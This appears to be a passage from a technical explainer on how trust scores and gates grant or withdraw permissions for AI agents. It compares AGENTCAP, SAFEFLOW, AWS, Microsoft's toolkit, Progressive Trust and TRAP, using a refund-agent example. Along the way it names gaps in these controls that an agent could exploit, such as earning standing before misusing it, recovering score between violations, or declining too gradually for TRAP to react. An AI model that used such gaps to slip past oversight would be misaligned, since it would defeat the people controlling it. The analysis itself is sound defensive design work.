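In simulations of 150 tasks, repeated five times, a system that matched agents to tasks by capability alone had a success rate of 89.1 per cent. Adding reputation raised the rate to 90.4 per cent, but rates varied by about two percentage points from run to run, so the increase may be due to chance.

### Losing trust faster than gaining it

A moving average with a single weight treats good and bad news alike. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use two formulas in AGENTCAP:

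after a normal outcome: t′ = t + r(1 − t), with r = 0.01

after an anomaly: t′ = t(1 − d), with d = 0.3

A normal outcome closes 1 per cent of the gap between the score and 1, while an anomaly removes 30 per cent of the score. The score is still a moving average, but failures weigh 30 times as much as successes. Starting from the default of 0.8, the refund agent's score rises to 0.891 after 60 successes, drops to 0.623 after its mistake and ends at 0.692. The agent would need 63 normal outcomes after the mistake to get back to 0.8, and 123 to return to 0.891. The gate blocks its payments while its score is below 0.8, so until then the normal outcomes would have to come from other actions.

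A score from this rule is not an estimate of the agent's success rate. If outcomes are independent, its long-run average equals

share of successes / (share of successes + 30 × share of failures)

An agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time therefore has an average score of 0.77, and its score will be below a threshold of 0.8 much of the time. To average 0.8, an agent can have at most one anomaly for every 120 normal outcomes. A designer who sets the threshold at 0.8 because they would accept 80 per cent reliability is therefore requiring more than 99 per cent.

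That may be what a bank wants, but the published tests don't show that these are the right values. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings of the starting score, the two rates and the thresholds for revoking permissions. Depending on the setting, the system cut off a misbehaving agent after one to ten anomalies, and it still approved the one legitimate request in each trial. These tests measured how quickly the rule reacts, but not how often a generally reliable agent with occasional anomalies over several months would lose permissions it should keep.

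*SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, also has an asymmetric rule, but its scores move by addition:

t′ = t + δ / (1 + 0.01n)

Here n is the number of signals the system has already received about the agent, and δ depends on the signal. Good signals add between 0.01 and 0.02, and bad ones subtract between 0.02 and 0.03. Every agent starts at 1.0 and loses the right to write or delete when its score drops below 0.3.

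Because of the division, each signal counts for less as the history grows. A new agent would lose its write access after 27 flagged entries in a row, while an agent still at 1.0 after 1,000 signals would lose it after about 290. A long good record therefore protects an agent from losing access, which is dangerous if somebody takes over the agent or if it behaved well only to misuse its standing later. Under AGENTCAP's rule, a long record gives very little protection. Four anomalies take an agent with a perfect score below 0.3, only one more than it takes for a new agent.

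### The same record under four rules

| Rule | After 60 successes | After the failure | After 20 more successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta mean | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.976 |
| Wilson lower bound | 0.940 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| Moving average (w = 0.1, start 0.5) | 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.988 |
| AGENTCAP (start 0.8) | 0.891 | 0.623 | 0.692 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the refund agent keeps its permission at every stage under the Beta mean, the Wilson bound and the moving average. Under AGENTCAP's rule, it loses the permission at its first mistake and still lacks it 20 correct refunds later. A threshold, or a score that one organisation passes to another, therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the formula used to calculate the score.

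The order of events also affects the score under some rules. If the agent's one mistake had been its first refund, followed by 80 successes, the Beta mean and the Wilson bound would not change, but AGENTCAP's score would be 0.803, just enough to pass. If the mistake had come last, AGENTCAP's score would be 0.637. For an agent that never changes, this difference is due only to luck. The difference is useful only if recent events predict the next refund better than old ones do.

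### How much a record can prove

Thresholds such as 0.98 look strict, but a short record can be enough to meet them. Li, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEFLOW*, describe a protocol that controls which information an AI agent may see and act on. Each agent has a numbered level, and lower numbers mean more trust. To move one level up, an agent must have a Beta mean above 0.98, calculated from its last 100 operations. An operation is a success if it involved no violation, whether or not it was useful. The protocol starts from the same uniform belief as the Beta score above, so the number of successes needed to reach 0.98 is easy to work out:

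(s + 1) / (s + f + 2) = 0.98, which gives s = 48 + 49f

An agent with no violations reaches a score of exactly 0.98 after 48 successes and exceeds it after 49. With one violation, it needs 98 successes to exceed 0.98, which just fits into the window of 100. With two, it would need 147, so it cannot be promoted until the older violation drops out of the window.

After 49 clean operations, the agent's average is above 0.98, but under the protocol's starting assumptions the probability that its true success rate exceeds 0.98 is only 64 per cent. An agent that commits a violation in 5 per cent of its operations has an 8 per cent chance of completing its first 49 without one. The protocol demotes an agent immediately after a single violation, to a level at which it can no longer see the kind of information it mishandled.

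These figures assume that every operation counts equally. Li and colleagues in fact give more weight to operations on sensitive information, using

weight = c × e^(−k × level)

where c and k are positive numbers that the designer chooses. This stops an agent from earning promotion through a pile of trivial tasks, but careless values would block promotion altogether. An agent cannot see information more sensitive than its own level allows, so all its evidence carries the weight for that level or less. If that weight is 0.48 or lower, even 100 clean operations cannot lift the score above 0.98. With c = 1 and k = 0.5, the weight at level 2 is 0.37, and an agent that starts there stays there for good.

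The Wilson bound asks for considerably more evidence at the same threshold:

| Required lower bound | Actions needed with no failure | Actions needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 53 |
| 0.95 | 73 | 110 |
| 0.99 | 381 | 563 |
| 0.999 | 3,838 | 5,662 |

Each additional nine in the score requires roughly ten times as many actions. At 50 refunds a day with no mistakes, the shop could reach 0.9 in a day, 0.99 in eight days, and 0.999 in 77 days.

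Even these numbers are too small to reliably reveal rare and severe failures. Suppose the agent falls for a certain kind of forged invoice, which turns up once in 1,000 claims and costs the shop $5,000. The agent has a 68 per cent chance of handling 381 claims without meeting one, and would then have a flawless record and a bound of 0.99. The bound is correct, but it only rules out failure rates much above one in 100, and a rate of one in 100 would still mean a failure every other day.

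The shop can use the costs to work out how much evidence it needs. If letting the agent handle a large claim saves $10 of a clerk's time and a wrong payment loses $5,000, the agent can be wrong at most once in 500 large claims to break even. Reaching a Wilson bound of 0.998, which matches that error rate, takes 1,917 large claims without an error. At two such claims a day, this would take more than two and a half years, and the shop will probably have replaced the model by then. A track record can justify raising the limit on common decisions where mistakes cost little, but for rare, expensive ones the shop needs protection that does not depend on the score, such as a manager's approval or a cap on daily losses.

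Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting events by their value so that a trader cannot build a reputation on negligible sales, but this also lets one large success raise a score too much. If a $50 refund counts once, a $5,000 refund would count 100 times, whether the agent handles it correctly or not. A new agent that gets one $5,000 refund right would jump from 0.5 to 101/102, or 0.99. It is safer to weight only the failures by value, or to keep a separate score for large claims.

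### Forgetting old events

All these sample sizes assume that the agent's success rate stays fixed. If the supplier changes the model, or fraudsters find a new trick, the old record describes conditions that no longer exist. Jøsang and Ismail deal with this by shrinking the old counts a little whenever a new event arrives:

s′ = λs + 1 after a success, with f′ = λf

f′ = λf + 1 after a failure, with s′ = λs

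The forgetting factor λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, every event keeps its full weight, and at 0, only the last event counts. With λ = 0.9, the refund agent's Beta score is 0.907 instead of 0.976, even though its only mistake now has almost no weight. The score is lower because the successes have lost weight too, and the whole record never counts for more than ten full-weight events.

Forgetting therefore caps the score. As successes continue without a failure, s approaches 1/(1 − λ), and the Beta mean approaches (2 − λ)/(3 − 2λ). The cap is 0.917 for λ = 0.9 and 0.813 for λ = 0.7. With either value, no agent could pass a gate that requires 0.95. Reaching SAFEFLOW's 0.98 would require λ above 0.979.

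ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, asked when this kind of forgetting improves predictions. In their small example with λ = 0.5, the score after five successes is 0.86 under the ordinary Beta model and about 0.75 with forgetting. One failure then lowers the ordinary score to 0.75 and the score with forgetting to just under 0.5. This larger drop may be sensible or an overreaction, depending on how the agent behaves.

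To find out, they compared the score with a model in which the agent switches between hidden states, each with its own success rate. Their main example has four states, with success rates of 100, 70, 30 and 0 per cent. The agent stays in its current state from one interaction to the next with a fixed probability, which they call its stability. They derived a formula for the score's expected squared error and plotted it for different forgetting factors.

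When the agent was more likely to switch states than to stay, forgetting almost nothing worked best, because the latest results came from a state the agent had probably just left, and its long-run average was a better guide. When the agent never switched, forgetting only discarded good evidence. Forgetting helped when the agent switched occasionally and then stayed in the new state for a while. The right forgetting factor depended on how often the agent switched, and for very stable agents a slightly wrong factor greatly increased the error. ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that forgetting is sensible only when changes are fairly infrequent.

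A rule of thumb from earlier work sets λ = 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of events over which behaviour stays the same. Nobody had a method for estimating m, but the rule does show how extreme some common settings are. At 50 refunds a day, λ = 0.9 implies that the agent's behaviour holds steady for only ten refunds, or about a fifth of a day. If the shop expects it to hold steady for a month, m is 1,500 and λ should be 0.9993.

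Changes to an AI agent are often easier to see than changes to the agents in that model, because the shop knows when it installs a new model version or edits the prompt. The shop can discount the old record on that date and leave it alone otherwise. Gradual forgetting is more useful for changes the shop cannot see, such as a shift in the kinds of claims customers make.

### Decay while an agent is idle

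A forgetting factor has no effect when nothing happens. An agent that has been switched off since spring keeps its score until its next action. Some schemes therefore also let the score drift back to the baseline as time passes. Jlassi and colleagues use a half-life of 30 days:

t′ = 0.5 + (t − 0.5) × 2^(−days/30)

The score moves halfway to 0.5 every 30 days. If the refund agent stops work with a score of 0.933, its score falls to 0.717 after 30 days and 0.608 after 60. It drops below the 0.8 threshold on the 16th day.

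The reasons for such a rule are weaker for software than for people, because a model with the same weights and prompt is as capable after two months away as it was before, whereas a clerk may be out of practice. The model's surroundings may have changed, however, such as the shop's returns policy or the format of the order database. A half-life is a proxy for these changes, and no single figure will suit them all. Jlassi and colleagues did not vary the 30-day figure in any of the three benchmarks they used to test their system, so it is best read as a placeholder.

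The formula also raises low scores over time. An agent whose misbehavior brought its score down to 0.2 rises to 0.425 after 60 days of inactivity. Waiting can never raise a score past 0.5, so it can only get an agent through gates with thresholds below that. If a designer added this decay to AGENTCAP, which isolates an agent when its score drops below 0.3, an agent isolated at 0.274 would be back above 0.3 in less than six days. To prevent this, the designer can let time lower scores but never raise them. Some specifications contain decay clauses that contradict each other about whether time can raise a score, as discussed in the section on specification errors.

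Another weakness of this kind of decay is that it ignores the length of the record. Two agents with a score of 0.933, one from 81 refunds and one from 8,000, both drop to 0.608 in 60 days, although the shop knows far more about the second. Shrinking the counts of successes and failures instead would preserve the difference. After two half-lives, the first agent's 80 successes and one failure would count as 20 successes and 0.25 failures, and its Wilson bound would be 0.82 instead of 0.608. The bound for a larger record would hardly move. A badly behaved agent would still gain nothing by waiting, because a smaller record with the same share of successes always has a lower Wilson bound.

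### Separate scores for separate kinds of work

A single score combines the agent's results from every kind of work it does. If it handles 950 claims for broken lamps perfectly and gets all of its 50 claims for stolen parcels wrong, its overall success rate is 95 per cent, and a gate with a threshold of 0.9 would still let it handle claims for stolen parcels. Some designers therefore keep a separate score for each domain, or kind of work.

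Jlassi and colleagues keep the scores for each field strictly separate. An agent with an excellent record in coding starts at a neutral 0.5 when it first contributes to a medical question, and the software never falls back on an overall average. They want to prevent an agent's reputation in one field from overriding a specialist in another, and to limit what a hijacked agent can do with the reputation it has built up. In a test on synthetic data, the software wrongly replaced a correct entry in 12.7 per cent of the conflicts it decided when it used the real scores, compared with 15.5 per cent when every trust score was fixed at 0.5. It also decided more conflicts with the real scores, 58 per cent instead of 33. The test conditions favoured separate scores, because the data were built so that sources differed in reliability from question to question.

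Qi and colleagues also keep a separate moving average for each of ten skills, such as planning a route or understanding instructions. Each task updates only the scores for the skills it required. Scores therefore don't decay when a skill goes unused, but an agent can keep a high score for a skill it has not used since its model changed. When a task that needed several skills goes wrong, somebody also has to decide which of them failed.

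The main drawback of separate scores is that each needs its own evidence. If the shop divides claims into ten types, each type needs 35 flawless refunds to reach a Wilson bound of 0.9 and 381 to reach 0.99. For common types this takes a few weeks or months. A type that makes up 1 per cent of claims comes up every other day, so the agent would need 70 days to reach 0.9 and more than two years to reach 0.99. If the shop also shrank old counts with a 30-day half-life, the record for that type would never grow beyond the equivalent of 22 refunds, so its bound would never exceed 0.85.

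The shop could soften this by using evidence from similar work. It might start the agent's score for broken vases at its success rate for broken lamps instead of at 0.5, but give that rate the weight of only ten imaginary refunds, so that real results with vases would soon outweigh it. This is harder to justify between unlike tasks, and hardest between small claims and large ones, because large claims attract more determined fraud. For large claims, the agent can gather evidence without new authority by drafting decisions that a clerk approves or corrects, as in Weber and Taneja's apprenticeship scheme. At two large claims a day, 35 correct drafts in a row would take 18 days.

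## How a score becomes a permission

The simplest gate compares the score with a single threshold, such as the 0.90 that the refund agent must pass before its limit can rise from $50 to $5,000. A single threshold is easy to explain and audit, but it gives an agent at 0.901 a limit a hundred times higher than an agent at 0.899, and the outcome of one refund can move a score across that gap. Most designers therefore put several steps between the lowest and highest limits, and set different conditions for raising and lowering an agent's limit.

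### Tiers, margins and waiting periods

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, an architecture guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a typical system of tiers, which are named score bands, each with fixed permissions. The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers the agent's last 50 actions.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0 to 40 | Read and list |
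| Supervised | 41 to 70 | Also write, but a human approves high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71 to 90 | Execute and modify, while the system flags anomalies for review |
| Autonomous | 91 to 100 | Everything, with human audits afterwards |

Every agent starts on probation, however well it did in tests. A rule outside the agent's own program blocks writing and deleting, and promotion removes that rule. The system also leaves forbidden tools out of the list the agent sees, so the agent is unlikely to try them.

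Chance alone can move an agent's score back and forth across a boundary. Suppose the score were the success rate over the last 50 actions. For an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time, this rate has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so it would often cross the threshold of 91 for full access. The agent would repeatedly gain and lose that access, sometimes in the middle of a task, even though the agent itself had not changed.

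AWS deals with this by adding a margin. An agent must score 5 points above the bottom of a tier to enter it, but keeps the tier until its score falls to the bottom. It therefore becomes Trusted at 76 and loses that status at 71. Engineers call this hysteresis. Whether 5 points is enough depends on how much the score fluctuates. The AWS score combines accuracy, safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. If only accuracy varied, which has a weight of 25 per cent, the score's standard deviation would be about 1 point and the margin would be ample. If all five measures rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be 4.2 points, and agents would still often switch between tiers.

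With a margin, an agent at 73 may be Supervised or Trusted, depending on whether its score rose or fell to that point. To find out why the gate allowed an action, an auditor therefore needs both the agent's score and its tier at the time.

Waiting periods guard against a short run of good luck. AWS promotes an agent only if its score stays above the threshold for a full window of 50 actions. Each score in that window covers 50 actions, so a promotion can depend on up to 99 actions. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* instead requires seven days of observation before an agent moves to a higher tier.

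The shop needs a minimum number of refunds whose outcomes it knows, because neither kind of wait ensures both a large enough record and enough time for problems to appear. At 50 refunds a day, the agent would complete 99 actions in two days, long before the first broken lamp reached the warehouse. A seven-day wait leaves more time for complaints, but an agent that handled only three claims that week would also pass.

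### Microsoft's weights and thresholds

Microsoft (2026) released the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software for controlling agents, in April 2026. It scores each agent from 0 to 1000. In the calibration guide, Microsoft calculates the total from four components on the same scale:

score = 0.35 × compliance + 0.25 × task success + 0.25 × behaviour + 0.15 × identity

| Component | Example of a deduction | Points off the component | Points off the total |
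|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | One policy violation | 50 | 17.5 |
| Task success | One failed task | 100 | 25 |
| Behaviour | One anomaly, such as a burst of activity | 200 | 50 |
| Identity | Expired credentials | 200 | 30 |

A failed task thus lowers the score more than a policy violation does. If the refund agent can close a claim only by breaking a rule, it loses fewer points by breaking the rule than by failing the task. The guide also counts tasks in live service three times, which widens the difference. A shop that cares more about its rules than about finished claims would have to change these numbers.

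After a violation, the score recovers by 10 points for each day without another, but the guide does not specify whether those points go to the total or to the compliance component. If they go to the total, the agent regains the lost 17.5 points in just under two days, so it could break one rule every other day indefinitely without its score falling over time. If they go to the compliance component, recovery takes five days. The guide also measures compliance over at least the last seven days, which would keep the violation in the score for longer than either recovery period.

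The total places an agent in one of five tiers: Untrusted below 300, Probationary from 300, Standard from 500, Trusted from 700 and Verified Partner from 900. Microsoft also recommends a threshold for each kind of action, in three versions.

| Action | Regulated industries | General business | Internal tools and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Write data | 600 | 500 | 300 |
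| Send email | 700 | 600 | 400 |
| Put software into service | 800 | 700 | 500 |
| Delegate to another organisation | 900 | 800 | 700 |
| Administer the system | 950 | 900 | 800 |

A new agent with a registered identity and a verified human sponsor starts with a trust score of 600. In a regulated business, its first violation lowers the score to 582.5, and the agent loses the right to write data. An agent with a perfect score of 1000 can still administer the system after two violations, but loses that right after a third, which takes its score below 950.

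The two sets of rules can also conflict. The guide lets a score rise by up to 50 points a day, so an agent that starts at 600 could reach 700 in two days, but it could not become Trusted until the seventh day. This waiting period works only if the gate checks the agent's tier, and the guide's sample code checks only the score against the number an action requires. A business using the middle column could therefore let the agent deploy software on the second day.

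Microsoft's other documents describe different scores. The score in *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (draft specification, May 2026) has five components instead of four. Policy compliance and security each have a weight of 0.25, output quality has 0.20, and efficient use of resources and cooperation with other agents have 0.15 each. Every new agent starts at 500. The tiers are the same, but by default the system generally permits actions at 500 or above and withdraws the agent's credentials below 300. In *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), an agent must by default score at least 700 before another agent will accept it as a partner, so a newcomer at 500 must first earn 200 points from other work.

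The software has also changed since its release. The toolkit's package for the Rust programming language, described in Agent Governance Toolkit's *agentmesh 4.0.0*, is still a public preview. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, also a preview, describes the policy layer for version 5.0. This layer stores nothing between decisions. The host program sends it a complete snapshot of the situation each time, so a trust score can affect the decision only if the host includes it. Anyone who copies the guide's thresholds should therefore check which formula their installed version uses.

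### Promotion in Progressive Trust

Sato avoids a single total when deciding on promotion. The Progressive Trust draft has three levels of authority, and an agent moves up one level only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Each of the five measurements (self-assessment, judgment, effectiveness, precision and adaptability) meets the threshold for the agent's current level.
2. Each measurement draws on at least 20 sessions.
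3. No measurement is on a declining trend, by default over the last ten sessions.
4. No measurement has received a strongly negative entry in the last 30 days.
5. A human approves the promotion with a digital signature.

Meeting the first four conditions only produces a recommendation. Operators can set the thresholds, but they cannot switch off human approval. The draft gives no default thresholds. After approving, the human must also issue the agent a new credential.

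Sato illustrates the rule with a travel-booking agent. After ten sessions its scores are good, but the system recommends nothing because the record is too short. After 30 sessions, the agent has reached its goal 26 times and the system recommends a promotion, which the human approves. Thirty sessions is still a small sample. The Wilson lower bound for 26 successes in 30 is 0.70, so the agent's true success rate could be well below the observed 0.87.

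The second condition is also hard to apply to events that happen rarely. The draft defines a measurement's session count as the number of sessions that contributed to it. The booking agent had asked for human help only three or four times in its 30 sessions, yet Sato's example treats its judgment score as based on more than 20 sessions. Adaptability has the same problem, since it measures what an agent does after a refusal. Read literally, the condition would permanently bar an agent from promotion if none of its requests were ever refused. If sessions without a refusal also count, an agent could meet the condition with no evidence of its adaptability.

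Demotion needs only one trigger, such as a measurement below its threshold or a single strongly negative entry. The operator may let the system apply mild demotions automatically. But a strongly negative entry produces a recommendation of the highest urgency, which always waits for human approval. Most designers do the reverse. AWS, for example, demotes an agent immediately when its safety score drops below a minimum. One of Sato's strongly negative events is an urgent request for help that nobody answers. The system should then notify the human through the same channel where that request went unanswered, and the agent keeps its authority until somebody responds.

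A shop can close this gap with the draft's other mechanism, which lets the gate check the five measurements before each action. Sato's sample policy for changing a computer network's routing requires at least 0.80 for judgment, 0.70 for self-assessment, and 0.75 each for effectiveness and adaptability, along with a long enough record. The shop could write a similar rule for refunds above $50. A manager would still set the $5,000 ceiling, but the gate would stop those refunds as soon as one measurement fell too low and allow them again once it recovered, without waiting for the manager either time.

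### How quickly to withdraw authority

Shihab and colleagues studied the speed of demotion in detail. Their rule, the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy or TRAP, moves an agent between levels 0 and 5 according to a readiness score g, with the boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. At each reading, the system does the following:

1. It calculates g = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk, where each of the three signals lies between 0 and 1.
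2. If g has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last reading, it immediately lowers the agent to the level that matches the new g, unless the agent is already at or below that level. It also resets the count of good readings to zero.
3. Otherwise, if g is at least 0.05 above the top of the current level, it adds one to the count. When the count reaches three, the agent moves up one level and the count returns to zero.
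4. In all other cases, the agent keeps its level and the count returns to zero.

Suppose an agent is at level 3 and its readiness suddenly drops from 0.58 to 0.27. The agent falls to level 1 immediately. To get back to level 2, it needs three readings in a row of at least 0.40, and to get back to level 3, it needs three more of at least 0.55. No agent can be promoted to level 5, because that requires a readiness of 0.85 and the formula cannot produce more than 0.80.

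Shihab and colleagues tested TRAP on 100 simulated histories of 100 readings each. The signals held steady for 40 readings, deteriorated for the next 20, and then gradually recovered. No real agent took part, and the levels carried no permissions. They mainly compared TRAP with a symmetric rule, which needs three readings in a row to raise or lower an agent's authority and moves it one level at a time.

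When the decline was sudden, TRAP restricted the agent at the first bad reading. The symmetric rule acted two intervals later because it needed three bad readings. Once conditions improved, TRAP raised the agent's level again after an average of 10.7 intervals, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule.

This faster recovery is a limited advantage because it refers to the time to the first promotion, not the time to regain the old level. TRAP often demotes the agent further, which can make the first promotion easier to reach. If readiness falls to 0.18, TRAP puts the agent at level 0, where promotion requires 0.25. The symmetric rule, which also applies a margin to demotions, leaves the agent at level 1, where promotion requires 0.40. In 65 of the 99 histories that allow a comparison, the two rules first promoted the agent at the same time. TRAP also granted 55.5 per cent of its promotions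 during recovery while the trust signal was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0 per cent for the symmetric rule.

Shihab and colleagues then spread the same decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. They counted how many of the 20 intervals of deterioration the agent spent at a higher level than its readiness justified:

| How the decline arrived | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Authority never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
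| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

When readiness declined gradually, TRAP did about as badly as a system that never changes an agent's authority. This is because only the second step of the rule can lower a level, and that step responds to how far readiness has fallen since the last reading, not how low it is. A decline of 0.31 over ten intervals averages about 0.03 per interval. Even with random variation, the largest single fall in those histories was 0.094, just under the 0.10 that triggers a restriction. TRAP restricted the agent in only four of the 300 gradual histories, all among the fastest declines. The figure of 15.9 for the slowest decline is lower only because readiness took longer to fall below the agent's level.

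The symmetric rule compares readiness with the boundary of the current level, so it detects any decline that goes far enough. It is always slow to respond because it lowers the agent only one level at a time, and only once readiness is 0.05 below the boundary.

TRAP's weakness also means that more frequent monitoring can make it miss a decline. If the refund agent's readiness falls steadily by 0.31 over a day, a system that takes daily readings will restrict it. With hourly readings, each fall is only about 0.013, so the system will do nothing. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that lowers the level whenever readiness stays too low, but they did not test it. A designer could also combine the two rules, lowering the level immediately after a sharp drop, as TRAP does, or after three bad readings, as the symmetric rule does. This would probably have caught both sharp and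 gradual declines in these simulations, though the gradual ones only after some delay.

### When a good average hides a failed check

TRAP, the Microsoft guide and AWS all add several measures into one number, so a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. With Microsoft's weights, an agent that has broken policy so often that its compliance is 0 still scores 650 if its other components are perfect. That is enough to write data in a regulated business and to send email in an ordinary one. In the AWS scheme, an agent with a safety score of 0 could still reach 80, which is within the Trusted tier, so AWS also checks safety separately. It also limits the safety score when human operators often reject the agent's proposed actions. If they reject 30 per cent of them, the safety score cannot exceed 70.

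Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, argues that no score should authorise a consequential action. A conjunctive gate opens only if every required condition holds, and it treats any condition it cannot evaluate as failed. Scores may still help to decide what to check or whom to ask, but they cannot make up for a failed condition. AGENTCAP and Sato's sample policy for network routing take a similar approach. In AGENTCAP, the trust score is only one of seven conditions on each request.

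To compare the two approaches, Zabolotnii built 174 cases in which a coding agent proposes to write to a file. Half were harmless and half contained a fault, such as a path that leads outside the permitted folder or a disguised password. The score adds up three warning signs about the proposed change, with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and does not take the agent's past conduct into account. The gate refuses the change when the score reaches 0.6. Zabolotnii took these values from an example in a software vendor's documentation.

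The score rule admitted 56 of the 63 changes that the gate should have blocked, and all 24 that it should have sent to a human. No single warning sign reaches the 0.6 threshold, so a change with only one serious fault always passes. The seven changes that the rule caught each set off two signs, for a total of 0.70.

The conjunctive gate blocked all 63. It initially let through seven of the 24 changes that needed review, but none after Zabolotnii improved its detectors. The second result makes the gate look better than it is, because it comes from the same cases that had exposed the detectors' gaps. The gate also refused two of the 87 harmless changes.

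But the weighted sum can do just as well with different settings. With weights of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45 and a threshold of 0.05, it made the same decision as the conjunctive gate in every case, including the two mistaken refusals. Zabolotnii proves exactly when this happens. Suppose each warning sign is either 0 or 1, both rules use the same detectors, all weights are positive, and each sign appears alone in at least one case. Then the two rules always agree if, and only if,

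0 < threshold ≤ smallest weight

If the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, any one warning sign is enough for a refusal, as in the conjunctive gate. If the threshold is higher than the weight of some warning sign, a case with only that sign passes the score rule but fails the conjunctive gate. The two rules therefore agree only when good results elsewhere cannot offset a single fault.

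A similar calculation works for a trust score, where a higher number is better. With Microsoft's weights, an agent that gets 0 for identity and full marks for everything else scores 850. If each component could only be 0 or 1000, a threshold above 850 would stop every agent with a failed component. In the regulated column, only delegation to another organisation and system administration have thresholds above 850, and in the column for internal tools, nothing does. In practice the components take values in between, so high scores on some can more easily make up for a low score on another. An agent with five policy violations and an otherwise perfect record scores 912.5 and may still delegate work to another organisation.

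A second test showed the limits of both rules. A language model from another company, which was given only the written policy and a public description of the checks, wrote 124 new cases, 79 of them faulty. The conjunctive gate and the retuned score both admitted the same 35 faulty changes. With the vendor's original settings, the score admitted 78. Of the 35, two were due to a defect in the test setup, 11 contained placeholder passwords that the detector is designed to ignore, and six involved a kind of fault the gate was not meant to catch. The other 16 were real misses, about a quarter of the faults that the gate should have caught. No detector responded to them, so neither way of combining the detectors could have caught them.

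The experiment is therefore a good argument against careless weights, but not against scores as such. Zabolotnii also wrote the first set of cases, the detectors and the gate, and all the warning signs were simple yes-or-no signals. Most measures of an agent's record are graded and noisy, so a conjunctive gate, which requires every threshold to be met, will sometimes block a reliable agent. Suppose such an agent meets each of five thresholds 95 per cent of the time, missing only by chance, and the misses are independent. It will meet all five at once only 77 per cent of the time, so the gate will block it almost a quarter of the time.

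The shop can sensibly make a condition mandatory when the gate can check it directly. The order must exist, the card must match, and the amount must be within the limit, whatever the agent's record. When the shop has only noisy measures, such as the agent's accuracy over the last 50 claims, it can average them and set a low minimum for each, so that a single measure closes the gate only when it is clearly bad.

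Zabolotnii's scheme also limits a human approval to the versions of the policy, software and input that the reviewer saw. The approval lapses if any of them changes before the action. A simpler version that accepted old approvals and checks after such changes chose the right next step in only 13 of 18 hand-written test sequences. The same principle would suit promotions. If a manager approved the $5,000 limit and the supplier then replaced the model, the approval would lapse because it was given for the old model.

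### Matching the threshold to the possible harm

Some designers set the required score according to how much damage an action could do. Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (2026), a draft specification for another part of the toolkit, uses scores between 0 and 1 and sets the required score according to whether the action can be undone.

| Kind of action | What the agent needs |
|---|---|
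| Only reads information | No minimum score |
| Changes something and can be at least partly undone | A score above 0.60 |
| Changes something permanently | A score above 0.95 and agreement from others in the system |
| Administers the control system itself | Approval by a human engineer, whatever the score |

An agent can also ask for more authority for five minutes by default and an hour at most. To make permanent changes this way, the agent needs a score of only 0.85, but a sponsor must vouch for it.

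Reversibility is easy to determine in advance, but it is only a rough guide to harm. A $5 payment that the shop cannot recover would need a score above 0.95, while a $4,000 payment that it can partly recover would need only 0.60. Reading a customer's file counts as harmless, although nobody can undo a leak. The draft reduces this risk by denying network access to agents at the lowest level, so that they cannot easily send the file's contents elsewhere.

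Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of security research on AI agents, propose a formula that takes the size of the harm into account:

safety margin = trust / risk

Trust here is the product of two ratings, one for the information the agent is relying on and one for its current plan. Risk is the potential destructiveness of the action, and the margin is trust divided by risk. The agent may act alone if the margin is above an upper threshold and must ask the user if it is between the upper and lower thresholds. The system refuses the action if the margin is below the lower threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 1.5 and 1, and the shop rates both the customer's evidence and the agent's plan at 0.9, so trust is 0.81. The agent can handle a claim with a risk of 0.2 alone, must ask about one with a risk of 0.7, and may not pay one with a risk of 0.9.

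Because trust is a product, a good plan cannot make up for weak evidence. If the evidence rates only 0.1, trust cannot exceed 0.1. But trust and risk have no common unit, so it is not obvious what it means for a trust of 0.81 to be larger than a risk of 0.7. Whoever assigns the numbers decides the outcome, and Shi and colleagues do not give a method for measuring them.

Money provides a common unit for the refund desk. The earlier break-even calculation for $5,000 claims works for any amount: the highest acceptable error rate is the $10 of a clerk's time that the agent saves, divided by the size of the claim. With the Wilson lower bound, this gives a required score and a minimum record for each size:

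| Size of claim | Highest acceptable error rate | Required lower bound | Refunds needed with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 20% | 0.80 | 16 |
| $200 | 5% | 0.95 | 73 |
| $1,000 | 1% | 0.99 | 381 |
| $5,000 | 0.2% | 0.998 | 1,917 |

The shop can now raise the limit in stages as the record grows, instead of jumping from $50 to $5,000. These thresholds suit only a score that estimates the agent's success rate, which Microsoft's and AGENTCAP's scores do not. The refunds in the last column should also resemble the claims that a higher limit would allow.

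Thresholds for individual actions also don't limit the total loss. A fraudster who cannot get a $5,000 claim past the gate may submit a hundred $50 claims, each of which needs only the lowest score. To prevent this, the gate has to add up recent payments, both for each customer and across all of the agent's customers, and require the score that matches the running total.

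## Checking a trust specification for errors

An update rule and a gate can each look sensible but fail when combined. TRAP has a top level that no agent can reach, and under Microsoft's weights an agent can lose fewer points by breaking a rule than by leaving a task unfinished. A designer can find such faults before any agent runs by writing a formal specification, which defines every state the system can be in, every event that moves it between states, and the properties it should have. The definitions must be precise enough to prove each property or find a counterexample. For example, "the agent should regain trust gradually" is too vague to test, but it could be replaced with "no single event raises the refund limit by more than $500."

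### Properties of an update rule

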